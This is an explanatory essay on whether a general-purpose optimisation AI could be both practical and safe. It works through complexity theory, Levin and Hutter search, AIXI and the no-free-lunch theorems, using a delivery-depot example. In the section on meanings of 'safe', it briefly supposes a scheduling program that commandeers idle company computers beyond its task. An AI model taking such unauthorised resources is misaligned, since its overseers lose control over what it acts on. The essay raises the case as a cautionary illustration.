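# Can a general problem-solving AI be both fast enough and safe?

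## The question and the terms it needs

A general optimiser is a proposed kind of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that would take an exact statement of a hard problem, search for a good answer or plan, and return it. It would have no goals that outlast the problem and would take no actions of its own. Someone who wanted a new drug molecule or a cheaper power grid would write the problem down, wait days or months, and then decide what to do with the answer. The idea appeals to people who worry about AI systems acting in the world, because only humans would act on the answers. People disagree about whether anyone could build such a machine and whether it would be safe.

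The forum post *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* describes one of several versions of the idea, an AI that would solve only optimisation problems whose answers people can check efficiently, such as protein folding, finding mathematical proofs, or designing software to a specification. It was a plan for developing a self-improving system safely from the start, whereas many other proposals would lock a finished and possibly hostile AI in a sealed computer. Its author saw no catastrophic flaw in the plan but warned that there might still be one.

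Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, describes the wider family of AI that the proposal belongs to. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can work in any field much as a person can. A task-directed AGI would carry out orders of limited scope, each of which it can finish with bounded effort. It differs from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. One kind of task-directed AGI is the oracle, which only answers questions. A general optimiser is close to an oracle whose questions are all optimisation problems.

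### Objective, checker and search

Consider a parcel depot with two vans and a hundred parcels to deliver. The dispatcher has to decide which parcel goes in which van, and in what order each driver visits the addresses. She wants the vans to cover as few kilometres as possible. Each van can carry only so much weight, and some customers are at home only before noon.

This is an optimisation problem in the textbook sense. IBM's *What are optimization algorithms?* gives the general form: find the x in a set X that makes f(x) as small as possible, subject to conditions of the form g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0. Here X is the set of all conceivable schedules, the *search space*. The function f is the *objective*, in this case total kilometres. A condition of the type g(x) ≤ 0 is that a van's load minus its capacity must not exceed zero, and one of the type h(x) = 0 is that the number of times a parcel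 gets delivered, minus one, must equal zero. The allowed answers, the objective and the constraints together make up the *problem formulation*, and an *optimisation process* is any procedure that searches the candidates for one that scores high on the objective. (Fewer kilometres count as a higher score.)

A *checker* is a procedure that decides quickly and mechanically whether a proposed answer meets the formulation. For the depot, it is a short program that confirms that every parcel appears once, adds up the weights, compares arrival times with the hours customers gave, and totals the distance. The checker works the same way whether the schedule came from a dispatcher, a computer or a lucky guess. Much of the hope for safety rests on this, because people would not have to trust whatever found the answer.

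Such a program can confirm that a schedule obeys the rules and takes 312 kilometres, but it needs a *certificate*, extra evidence supplied with the answer, to confirm that no shorter schedule exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recommends that buyers of routing software demand this sort of evidence where it is available, in the form of a checkable lower bound, meaning a distance that no permitted schedule can beat. If the lower bound is 305, the dispatcher knows that her schedule is at most seven kilometres longer than the shortest possible one.

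A *general optimiser* is an optimisation process that accepts problems from any field, without anyone rebuilding it for each. Present systems have gone a little way towards this. *optimize_anything*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents a single search system that uses a large language model to improve pieces of text, such as programs, designs or instructions. The system found scheduling algorithms that cut cloud-computing costs by 40%. It also wrote low-level programs for graphics chips, of which 87% matched or beat those in the widely used PyTorch library, and improved on a reported record for packing 26 circles. Searching several related tasks together worked better than searching each alone with the same budget per problem. These are the developers' own results, and they come from fields where a computer can score a candidate automatically. They support the view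 that one process can serve several fields, but they don't show that it can serve every field.

Finally, *practical time* means a time and cost that a person who needs the answer could accept, from hours to months, on existing computers. The dispatcher needs an answer before the vans leave, whereas a drug company might be willing to wait several months.

### How the number of candidates grows

If we ignore the order of the visits, we only have to choose which van takes each parcel. One parcel allows two candidate assignments, two parcels allow four, ten allow 1,024, and n parcels allow 2^n. This growth is exponential because each additional parcel doubles the number of candidates. We will assume that a computer could examine 10^18 candidates a second. This is generous, because the largest supercomputers perform roughly 10^18 single arithmetic operations a second, and examining a whole candidate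 takes many operations.

| Parcels | Ways to divide them between two vans | Time to try every one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 10^18 | about a second |
| 80 | about 10^24 | two weeks |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 120 | about 10^36 | 42 billion years |

Twenty more parcels multiply the work by about a million. Faster computers help less than one might expect. In *From AGI to ASI*, a survey of how AI could develop beyond human level, the Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. A full tenfold gain would let the dispatcher add three parcels, but the actual number would be nearer two, because the algorithmic gains are in training AI models and don't speed up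 a program that simply tries every candidate.

The running times of other methods grow far more slowly. If a procedure needed n^3 steps for n parcels, a hundred parcels would take a million steps, and two hundred would take eight times as many. A running time is *polynomial* if the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's size, and computer scientists usually count polynomial methods as efficient. Nobody running a depot tries every candidate, but the difficult question is whether a clever method can avoid doing so in every case.

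### The worst case, and finding versus checking

Dividing the depot's parcels between vans is easier on some mornings than others. If half of the parcels go to one village and half to another at the far end of the valley, the division is obvious. If the addresses are scattered evenly over the town and the parcels only just fit, a great many divisions may look about equally good, with nothing to guide the search. The *worst case* is the hardest input of a given size. A guarantee about the worst case has to cover every possible set of parcels, including sets that will never occur in practice.

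A method with a poor guarantee may therefore still be the better one to use. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares two procedures for sorting a list. Merge sort has the better worst case, but quicksort is usually faster and programmers often prefer it. Route-planning software likewise relies on *heuristics*, rules that usually speed up a search but carry no guarantee, such as putting neighbouring addresses in the same van.

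The best-known open question in computer science concerns worst cases and is stated in terms of yes-or-no problems. The dispatcher's problem takes this form if we ask whether there is a schedule of at most 300 kilometres. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can decide in polynomial time, even in the worst case. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. The dispatcher's question is in NP because a schedule of, say, 298 kilometres would prove that the answer is "yes". If the best schedule found so far is 301 kilometres, a shorter one may still exist, and if none does, there may be no short proof that the answer is "no".

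Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same, that is, whether a computer that can quickly check an answer can also always quickly find one. The Axios reporters Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference between finding and checking with a Sudoku puzzle, which may take an hour to fill in and seconds to check. Most specialists expect that P and NP differ. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in this at 96%. The dispatcher's question is among the hardest in NP, in the sense that an efficient method for every possible schedule would yield an efficient method for every other problem in the class.

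If P and NP differ, no method can be exact and efficient on every input of such a problem. An efficient method could still be exact on the inputs that people actually have, or come within one per cent of the best answer on nearly all of them. A proof that P equals NP would not by itself deliver a useful optimiser, because, as Basu and Sabin note, the shortcut might be too slow to use. A running time of n^100 is polynomial, but for a hundred parcels it comes to 10^200 steps. There is already a similar gap between theory and practice for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying many conditions at once. An algorithm of October 2026 was a breakthrough in theory, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reports that it beats trying every possibility only when the number of conditions has thousands of digits.

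### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a general optimiser safe may be making any of these claims:

- The process does nothing but search. It reads the formulation, computes, returns an answer and stops.
- The answer does no harm when someone uses it.
- The answer is what the asker wanted, which may differ from what the asker wrote down.

Arbital lists research problems that correspond roughly to each claim. Work on oracles and "boxed" AI deals with limits on what the system can do to the world, "low impact" deals with side effects, and "task identification" deals with identifying what the user wants done. It makes sense to treat the claims separately because any of them can be true while another is false.

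Suppose the depot's program does nothing but search. The dispatcher wrote no rule about breaks, so the shortest schedule keeps one driver at the wheel for fourteen hours, and he falls asleep on the ring road. She adds one. The next schedule is short and hurts nobody, but it still isn't what she wanted, because it reaches the office district at six in the morning, when nobody is there to take the parcels, and half of them come back to the depot.

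An answer can also fully satisfy the person who asked for it and still harm others. A dispatcher who cares only about fuel may accept a plan that leaves a van across the entrance of an ambulance station every day at noon. Someone with worse intentions could use the AI to plan a smuggling route. Arbital lists moral hazard as the obvious disadvantage of an AI that performs the tasks its users set, because the temptation to misuse it lasts as long as they have it.

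In the remaining case, a program takes over idle computers elsewhere in the company to speed up its work, then returns the schedule the dispatcher hoped for. The schedule is harmless, but the program did something other than search, and next time it might take over something that matters more.

The checker would pass all these schedules because each meets the formulation. Eurasia Review therefore treats a solver's records as supplementing, rather than replacing, real-world checks on road closures and other conditions that a mathematical model may omit.

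### The two claims, and why they interact

The feasibility claim is that one optimisation process could take problems from any field and return good answers in practical time, for enough of the problems that people care about. Sceptics object that the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs their argument, drawing largely on the writer Ramez Naam: most tasks worth solving belong to hard complexity classes, computers can solve these only at small sizes, and so even a far better machine would solve only slightly larger ones, with slightly larger benefits. The essay rejects every step, arguing that real inputs are often easier than the worst case, an approximate answer is often good enough, more hardware is available to those who can pay for it, and a small advantage can have large consequences.

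Specialisation, one of the escapes the essay lists, means using a method that fits only one kind of input. This is awkward for a *general* optimiser, though, because a machine that accepts any problem could benefit only if it could work out for itself which special method each problem needs, or invent one.

The safety claim is that people can make such a machine safe by restricting how they put problems to it and by asking several independent systems for plans. Arbital gives some reasons to think that limited tasks are easier to make safe. Describing "cure cancer" and the side effects to avoid is presumably simpler than describing everything that humans value. Even so, the entry suggests only that the difficulty might fall from impossible to "insanely difficult".

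These claims need to be considered together because both depend on how the problem is formulated. Suppose the dispatcher worries that a program free to pick among thousands of nearly equal schedules could pick one for reasons unrelated to the task. She can remove that freedom by accepting only a schedule proven to be the shortest. But this safety rule forbids the approximate answers that made the problem feasible. The program now has to rule out every competing schedule, and a job that took minutes may take years.

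A restriction can also make planning faster. Suppose the depot delivers to the north of the town on Mondays and to the south on Tuesdays, so that she has time to read each plan before the vans leave. A hundred parcels then become two lots of fifty, and trying every division of fifty parcels takes about a thousandth of a second at the speed assumed above, although the vans may drive further over the two days.

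Other restrictions are hard to write down. Requiring a minimum break for drivers adds one comparison to the check, but there is no such test for whether a schedule makes the streets more dangerous for children. Before any search could respect that restriction, somebody would have to build a model of the town's traffic that is accurate enough to trust and simple enough to search.

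## Universal search, an algorithm that solves any checkable problem

A general optimiser of a kind has existed on paper since 1973, when the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973), a two-page note. The note covers problems of the form "given x, find a y such that A(x, y) holds", where y is not vastly longer than x and an algorithm can test A(x, y) in polynomial time. At the depot, x is the morning's list of parcels and a limit of 300 kilometres, y is a schedule, and A is the checker. The note is best known for showing that six such problems are as hard as any other of their type, which Stephen Cook discovered independently in North America. Its second theorem is that every problem of this form has an algorithm with the best possible running time, up to a constant factor and an added term polynomial in the length of x.

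Levin didn't prove the theorem or describe the algorithm in the note. Russian papers of the time were known for omitting proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *The Levin Translation* (2024). In *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, Trakhtenbrot (1984) suggests that the missing description is one reason the theorem never got the attention it deserved. Trakhtenbrot's group in Novosibirsk never learned what Levin's algorithm was.

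### Running every program at once

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, gives the example of someone who has two algorithms for a problem and doesn't know which is faster. She can run both side by side, each at half speed, and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's search does the same with all possible programs, including those nobody has written yet.

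A program is a string of bits, so a computer can list them all, but there are infinitely many and they cannot have equal shares of its time. Instead, a program of length l bits gets a share of 2^-l. These shares add up to at most one if no program is the beginning of another. This is because 2^-l is also the chance that a series of coin tosses, each giving one bit, starts with a given program of l bits. Since no program is the beginning of another, the series can start with at most one program, so the chances cannot add up to more than one.

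Suppose there are only four programs, with the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. The search gives them a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the time. Program 0 loops forever. Program 10 prints "Hello World", which the checker rejects. Program 110 produces a schedule of 295 kilometres after 900 steps, and the checker needs another 100 steps to confirm it. Since program 110 gets every eighth step, the whole search stops with a valid schedule after 8,000 steps, while program 111 is still running. Nobody had to know beforehand which program would work.

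The general bound follows in the same way. Let p be any program that solves the problem, l its length, and t the number of steps it needs, including checking. After T steps of the whole search, p has run for T · 2^-l steps. It finishes when this number reaches t, at T = 2^l · t. Another program may finish earlier, so the search takes at most 2^l · t steps. This holds for every program that solves the problem, including the one that minimizes 2^l · t.

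A real computer cannot run infinitely many programs at once, but it can work in phases. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) describes a version in which phase i restarts every program shorter than i bits and runs each program of length l for 2^(i−l) steps. The maximum time a phase can take at most doubles from one phase to the next. Restarting the programs adds little time, because all the phases up to and including the successful one take less than four times 2^l · t in total.

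The factor 2^l depends on the program, not on the number of parcels, so as the depot grows, the search takes at most a fixed multiple of the best program's time. If P equals NP, some program finds valid schedules in polynomial time whenever they exist, and Levin's search does too, even if nobody has discovered that program.

### What the factor costs

Suppose that the best program for some problem is 100 bits long and needs a million steps. Since 2^100 is about 10^30, the bound is about 10^36 steps, or some 40 billion years at 10^18 steps a second. A hundred bits is only about a dozen typed characters. Commercial route planners are millions of bits long, and for a program of one million bits, the factor of 2^1,000,000 has more than 300,000 digits. With the same running time, the search would find a 40-bit program in about a second and a 60-bit program in two weeks.

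Adding one bit to a program's length slows the search as much as doubling its running time. Levin's 1984 paper *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* uses this trade-off to describe the search in terms of answers. Each candidate answer has a number Kt, the smallest possible sum of the length of a program that produces it and the logarithm of that program's running time. In the example above, Kt is at most about 120, with 100 from the length and 20 from the million steps. Trying the candidates in order of increasing Kt is the fastest method up to a constant factor.

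The search tries schedules with a simple pattern early, such as one that sends even house numbers in one van and odd numbers in the other. It eventually reaches schedules with no pattern too, because a program can contain the schedule itself. Listing which of two vans takes each of a hundred parcels needs a hundred bits, plus a fixed number for the instruction to print them. So the search takes at most a constant factor longer than trying all 2^100 divisions. Trakhtenbrot saw such results as rehabilitating brute force, since the optimal method still goes through all the candidates, but in a better order.

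The guarantee covers only inputs that have a solution. If no schedule of at most 300 kilometres exists, the search keeps running, and the dispatcher cannot tell whether it is about to succeed. She could still use it to find shorter schedules by asking for at most 300 kilometres, then 299, and so on, and taking the last schedule it found before the vans leave. Hutter cites two 1997 papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues, who successfully applied Levin's search to fairly difficult problems in machine learning. One of the papers concerned neural networks with short descriptions, where the factor slows the search least.

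### Replacing trial runs with proofs

Levin's search pays the factor 2^l because it has to run a program to find out whether the program is any good. Marcus Hutter's algorithm tries to settle this by proof. The user supplies a slow but correct program, or another exact specification of the result. Three processes then share the computer:

- One process, with 10% of the time, lists all proofs in a formal system of logic, in order of increasing length. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p always gives the specified result, and takes at most t(x) steps on an input x, the process adds p and its time bound to a list.
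- Another 10% goes to calculating these time bounds for the input at hand and keeping track of the program with the lowest one.
- The remaining 80% goes to running that program for one step, then two, four, eight and so on, switching to a better program whenever the list offers one. The first run to finish gives the answer.

The total time is at most 5 · t(x) + d · s(x) + c, where s(x) is the time needed to calculate the bound t(x), and d and c depend on the program p but not on the input.

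The factor of 5 comes from the doubling. Once p is the best program on the list, the first run long enough for it has at most 2 · t(x) steps. The earlier, shorter runs add up to less than that, so the total is at most 4 · t(x) steps. These runs get only 80% of the computer's time, which raises the bound to 4 · t(x) / 0.8 = 5 · t(x).

Hutter illustrates this with multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster one takes a constant times n^2.81. Nobody knew whether a method with about n² log n steps existed. If one does, and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm already takes at most about 5 times as many steps on large enough tables.

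The exponential factor is now in the constants. For a proof of m bits, c is roughly 40 · 2^(m+1) · m². A proof of 1,000 bits fits into two lines of print, but it makes c more than 10^300 steps, far more than Levin's search needed for the 100-bit program. The other constant, d, is exponential in the length of the program and its time bound, although it multiplies only the time needed to calculate the bound, which is often short. A depot that used the algorithm every morning could save the list of proven programs and do the proof search only once, but this is not much help when the first run takes that long.

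The need for proofs also excludes useful programs. A heuristic that nearly always finds a good schedule but might occasionally fail never gets onto the list, since it can't be proved to always work. Hutter could not simply drop the requirement, because Manuel Blum had shown that some problems have no fastest program. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs without a proof. As Hutter points out, the algorithm is useless for poorly specified problems, such as keeping the streets safe for children.

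Hutter suggested that using better theorem-proving programs instead of listing all proofs might reduce the constants. He also asked whether programs with the best growth rates are always slow on inputs of practical size. The examples he knew suggested that they are, but he allowed that people might not have found better ones.

### AIXI and universal AI as an endpoint

Both algorithms need someone to state the problem first. Hutter also defined an agent, AIXI, that has to discover its problem while acting. It receives observations and a numerical reward from an unknown environment. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. It adjusts the weights as observations come in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Under the initial weighting, no other agent has a higher expected reward, although another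 may do better in a particular environment.

AIXI is more general than a general optimiser but less reassuring, because it acts on its surroundings and pursues reward for as long as it runs. No computer can run it, because the calculation it requires cannot be done exactly. Hutter's time-bounded version does at least as well as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and whose computing time is at most t. Its own computing time is of the order of t · 2^l, with the same factor of 2^l as Levin's search.

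*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Hutter and colleagues, places AIXI, or "universal AI", at the far end of a scale that runs from human-level AI through artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. Machines could approach that endpoint but never reach it. The paper compares the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern engine. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains. More generally, simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every field beyond toy examples, including chess. Progress there came from heuristics, better starting assumptions, and quick estimates of how promising a position is.

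They see some theoretical reason to think that present methods could achieve a great deal. Training a large model to predict enormous amounts of text may roughly approximate AIXI's predictive part, and one could add explicit planning. They don't consider this argument complete or conclusive.

Genewein and colleagues list several obstacles to progress, including a shortage of training data, the money and energy required, the possibility that neural networks are not enough, the growing difficulty of research, and deliberate slowdowns. Two more matter especially for a general optimiser. One is the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. If that is right, a machine searching for new physics might only recombine the physics it already has. Even if it could form new concepts, they would have to be tested at the speed of real experiments.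 The other is the "evaluation problem": improvement requires feedback that stays reliable when the system's work exceeds what people can do. Levin's search avoids this problem by requiring a checker, so it works only on problems for which somebody can write one. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether any of these obstacles would stop progress or only slow it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The problem so far has been speed, but one theorem also seems to rule out a general optimiser. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that an algorithm that does better than others on one class of problems must do worse on another.

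The smallest interesting case has three candidates, A, B and C, each with a value of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible objectives. The task is to find a 1. One method checks A, then B, then C, and another checks them in reverse order.

| Values at A, B, C | Looks needed, starting from A | Looks needed, starting from C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
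| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each method succeeds on the first look four times, on the second twice, and on the third once, so both columns add up to 11. A method that chose its next candidate based on what it had already seen would do no better. Among the objectives that agree with the values seen so far, exactly half have a 1 at any given unexamined candidate, so the next look succeeds in half of them whichever candidate the method picks. The same reasoning works for any number of candidates. It assumes that methods never examine a candidate twice. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) defends this assumption by arguing that credit for revisiting good candidates would be misleading.

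Now suppose we know that the values never fall from A to C. Only the objectives 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1 remain. On the three that contain a 1, starting from C always finds a 1 on the first look, for a total of three looks, while starting from A takes six. But if the assumption is false, the objective is one of the other four, and on those starting from C is slower, taking a total of eight looks compared with five when starting from A.

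The theorem is correct, but the inference from it also requires assuming that all objectives are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows how odd such a uniform assumption is. Under it, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky rather than a green one tomorrow. At the depot, knowing the length of one schedule would not help predict the length of another that differed only in the order of two neighbouring houses. In fact, the two lengths are usually close, and ordinary route planners rely on this when they improve a schedule by small changes.

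Nearly all objectives in the theorem's average are also ones that nobody could ever pose. An objective that assigns 0 or 1 to every division of a hundred parcels between two vans is a list of about 10^30 digits. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) notes, all but a tiny fraction of long sequences have no description much shorter than themselves. The dispatcher's objective fits on a page, as does any other that a person could type in. The theorem also concerns methods that learn about an objective only by trying candidates, while a general optimiser would receive the text of the problem and could work out some things from it before trying any.

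Problems that are simple to describe can still be hard to solve. The dispatcher's problem, for example, is hard but takes only a few lines to state. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, replaced the uniform average with one that favours objectives with short descriptions. They proved that some methods then do better than others, but that the advantage is limited, so an optimiser needs to know more about its problems than that they are simple.

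Levin's search can use such knowledge to divide its time among programs. *The New AI*, an overview of general methods, describes a version in which the shares of time follow any chosen probability distribution over programs, and the bound becomes t divided by the probability of the successful program. If experience with depots gave the right program a probability of one in a million, and it needed a million steps, the search would take about 10^12 steps, or a millionth of a second at the speed assumed earlier. Current AI systems acquire something like these probabilities through training. But the probabilities add up to at most one, so a larger share for programs that suit depots leaves less for programs that suit drug molecules or bridges. A search of this kind can accept every checkable problem, but it will be fast only where a person or an earlier computation has found out which problems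 tend to occur and what sort of program solves them.

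## How far computers get with two hard problems, the travelling salesman and 3-SAT

People have spent decades finding out which inputs to a few hard problems occur in practice and what sort of program handles them. Two of these problems are the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places, and 3-SAT, which is to determine whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. Both have come up in a dispute about whether hard problems would keep even a very advanced AI from achieving much.

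### Naam's argument from chemistry

Ramez Naam argued in two blog posts that an AI was unlikely to make itself more intelligent, use the added intelligence to improve itself again, and leave humans far behind almost at once. His reason was that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Gwern Branwen quotes both posts at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI* before rejecting the argument. Chemists, for example, have simulated molecules on computers since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing as it did then, yet the work is still difficult. The fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, take time proportional to the square of the problem's size, so a problem ten times as large takes a hundred times as long.

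Naam suspected that designing minds is similar. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence to be designed, then an AI with twice the ability of its builders can design a mind only about 1.4 times (√2) as intelligent as they could. Presumably this is how Naam concluded that the AI's successor would be only 70% as intelligent as the AI, since 1.4 is 70% of 2. One of his readers tried several growth rates in a spreadsheet that left out hardware improvements, and progress levelled off under almost every assumption of non-linear difficulty.

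Branwen replies that an AI that can copy itself can already make a successor 100% as intelligent, with almost no effort. The levelling-off depends on holding the amount of computation fixed. If each gain takes more computation than the last, someone with more computers can still achieve it, and progress may go well beyond human level before it stops. These points refute Naam's conclusion about self-improvement, although they don't show that rapid self-improvement will happen.

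A general optimiser doesn't need to design a successor, so the part of Naam's argument that matters for it is the premise that computers can solve most worthwhile problems only at small sizes. Naam gave the travelling salesman problem as an example and specified that he meant exact solutions.

### A round trip through Sweden

On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that measured 855,597 units on a mathematical map. The number of possible round trips has about 99,000 digits, so nobody could have compared them all. By June, researchers had proved that every round trip was at least 855,528 units long, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units, or less than 0.01 per cent, longer than the shortest. It took them until 20 May 2004 to raise this lower bound to 855,597, which proved that his tour was the shortest. According to Eurasia Review, the computation took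 the equivalent of about 85 years on one of the computers used.

*Branch and bound* is a standard way to prove such things without trying every tour. Suppose a van has to leave the depot, visit four addresses and return. Address A is close to the depot, while B, C and D lie together in a village some way off. The distances in kilometres are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
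| A | – | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| B | – | – | 3 | 4 |
| C | – | – | – | 3 |

The driver suggests going from the depot to B, C, D, A and back, which comes to 8 + 3 + 3 + 8 + 2 = 24 kilometres. Any round trip uses exactly two roads at every place, so adding up the lengths of the roads used at each place gives twice the length of the trip. The two shortest roads add up to 10 at the depot, 10 at A, 7 at B, 6 at C and 7 at D. These sums total 40, so no round trip can be shorter than 20 kilometres.

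That leaves a gap of four kilometres. To close it, we divide the round trips into groups and calculate a bound for each:

- Some trips don't use the road between B and D. The two shortest roads left at B are then 3 and 8, and the same is true at D. The total rises to 48, and the bound to 24.
- Some use the road between B and D but not the one between B and C. The sums are now at least 12 at B, 11 at C and 7 at D. With the 20 from the depot and A, this makes 50, for a bound of 25.
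- The rest use both of these roads. They can't also use the road between C and D, because the van would then circle round the village without ever returning to the depot. The sums are at least 7 at B, 11 at C and 12 at D, and the bound is again 25.

No group contains a trip shorter than 24 kilometres, so the driver's suggestion is the best possible. The list of groups and bounds is a certificate, and a checker only has to confirm that every round trip falls into one of the groups and that the sums are right.

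Five places have only 12 round trips, so listing them all would have been just as easy. The method is more useful on larger maps, where one bound can rule out an enormous number of tours. But whenever a group's bound is lower than the length of the best known tour, the program has to divide that group again. If this keeps happening, the number of groups keeps doubling, which brings back the exponential growth. Most of the work in serious solvers therefore goes into finding sharper bounds than the one used here.

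The Swedish computation was long but feasible. If the work divides evenly, a thousand such computers could do 85 years of it in about a month. The extra time proved that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest but did not improve it. A dispatcher who accepted only tours proven to be the shortest would have had to leave this one unused for fourteen months, in case another was 0.008% shorter.

Branwen's two larger examples are exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities and a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, found by 2007, that was within 0.0474% of the optimum. For this problem, the results fully support his reply that an approximate answer is usually good enough, and they give good support to his reply that typical inputs are easier than the worst case. However, specialists built these programs for one problem, so the programs' success doesn't show that a general optimiser would discover the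 same tricks.

The reply is less convincing for Naam's own example, chemistry, where the approximation often affects the objective itself. A travelling-salesman program that takes shortcuts in its search can still calculate the exact length of its tour, and a lower bound shows how much shorter the best tour could be. A chemistry program may find the molecule that scores best in a simplified simulation, but the real molecule may behave differently. A longer search cannot correct this, and a certificate would only confirm that the molecule is the best one in the simulation.

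### 3-SAT and the solvers that cope with it

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called *clauses*, on variables that can be true or false. Each clause offers up to three alternatives, and at least one of them has to hold. Here is a formula with four variables, a, b, c and d:

1. a is false, or b is true, or c is true.
2. a is false, or b is true, or c is false.
3. a is false, or b is false, or d is true.
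4. a is false, or b is false, or d is false.
5. a is true, or b is true, or d is true.
6. a is true, or b is false, or c is true.

There are 16 ways to set the variables. Suppose that a is true. If b is false, the first clause requires c to be true and the second requires it to be false. If b is true, the third and fourth clauses require opposite values of d. So a must be false, which rules out eight of the 16 settings and satisfies the first four clauses. Setting b and c to true satisfies the other two, whatever the value of d.

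Modern SAT solvers work in much the same way. They guess the value of a variable, deduce the other values this forces, and if they reach a contradiction, work out which guesses caused it. They then add a clause that forbids this combination of guesses, so they don't reach the same contradiction in another part of the search.

Like the dispatcher's question, 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP. A computer can translate any problem in NP into a 3-SAT formula in polynomial time, so a program that solved all 3-SAT formulas quickly could also plan delivery rounds, find short proofs or design circuits. It would come close to being a general optimiser for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

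Nobody has such a program for the worst case. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer needs about 1.618^n steps for n variables. The best guarantee before October 2026 was about 1.307^n steps, for an algorithm that makes random choices. For two decades, researchers had improved the base only in the fourth decimal place or later. The table ignores constant factors and again assumes 10^18 steps a second.

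| Variables | Settings to try, 2^n | Steps at 1.307^n | Time at 1.307^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^30 | 4 × 10^11 | less than a millionth of a second |
| 200 | 2 × 10^60 | 2 × 10^23 | two days |
| 300 | 2 × 10^90 | 8 × 10^34 | 2.4 billion years |
| 1,000 | 10^301 | 2 × 10^116 | 6 × 10^90 years |

Solvers have dealt with formulas of well over a million variables, though these figures make that look hopeless. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a 2012 paper by Rintanen, whose planning program turns a planning problem into clauses (some with more than three alternatives) and passes them to a solver. The formula for one benchmark problem, SATELLITE, had almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, and the program found a plan without taking back a single guess. At 1.307^n, the number of steps for that many variables would have 2.3 million digits.

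The number of variables in a formula is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. In a planning problem, the variables describe what is true and what happens at each moment, and they are closely connected. If a truck is in Lyon at noon, it is not in any other city at noon, it can't unload anything in Paris, and whatever it carries is in Lyon too. One guess by a solver may therefore settle thousands of variables. The same solvers can fail on a formula with far fewer variables if it lacks such connections, for example one that expresses the search for the key of a well-designed cipher.

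On an airport problem, Rintanen's program found a plan with 85 time steps and also proved a lower bound, that no plan with 65 steps exists. That proof involved 1.1 million variables and 108 million clauses. So solvers can sometimes rule out every alternative at this scale too, which is usually harder than finding a solution.

The solvers aren't guaranteed to finish quickly. Someone who gives a general optimiser a new kind of problem can't tell from its size whether the answer will come in a minute or never. Branwen's point about typical cases holds for the kinds of formula that people have met before, but these are typical only of what engineers have so far wanted to know.

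### Two algorithms that would disprove a hypothesis

One way around a complexity barrier, according to Branwen, is for a widely believed conjecture to turn out to be false. This now seems to have happened. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH), which states that researchers lowering the 1.307 can never get below some number greater than 1, perhaps 1.1 or 1.0001. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had disproved the hypothesis, and Anthropic made a similar claim a few hours later. According to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, both models had arrived at their proofs on 16 October.

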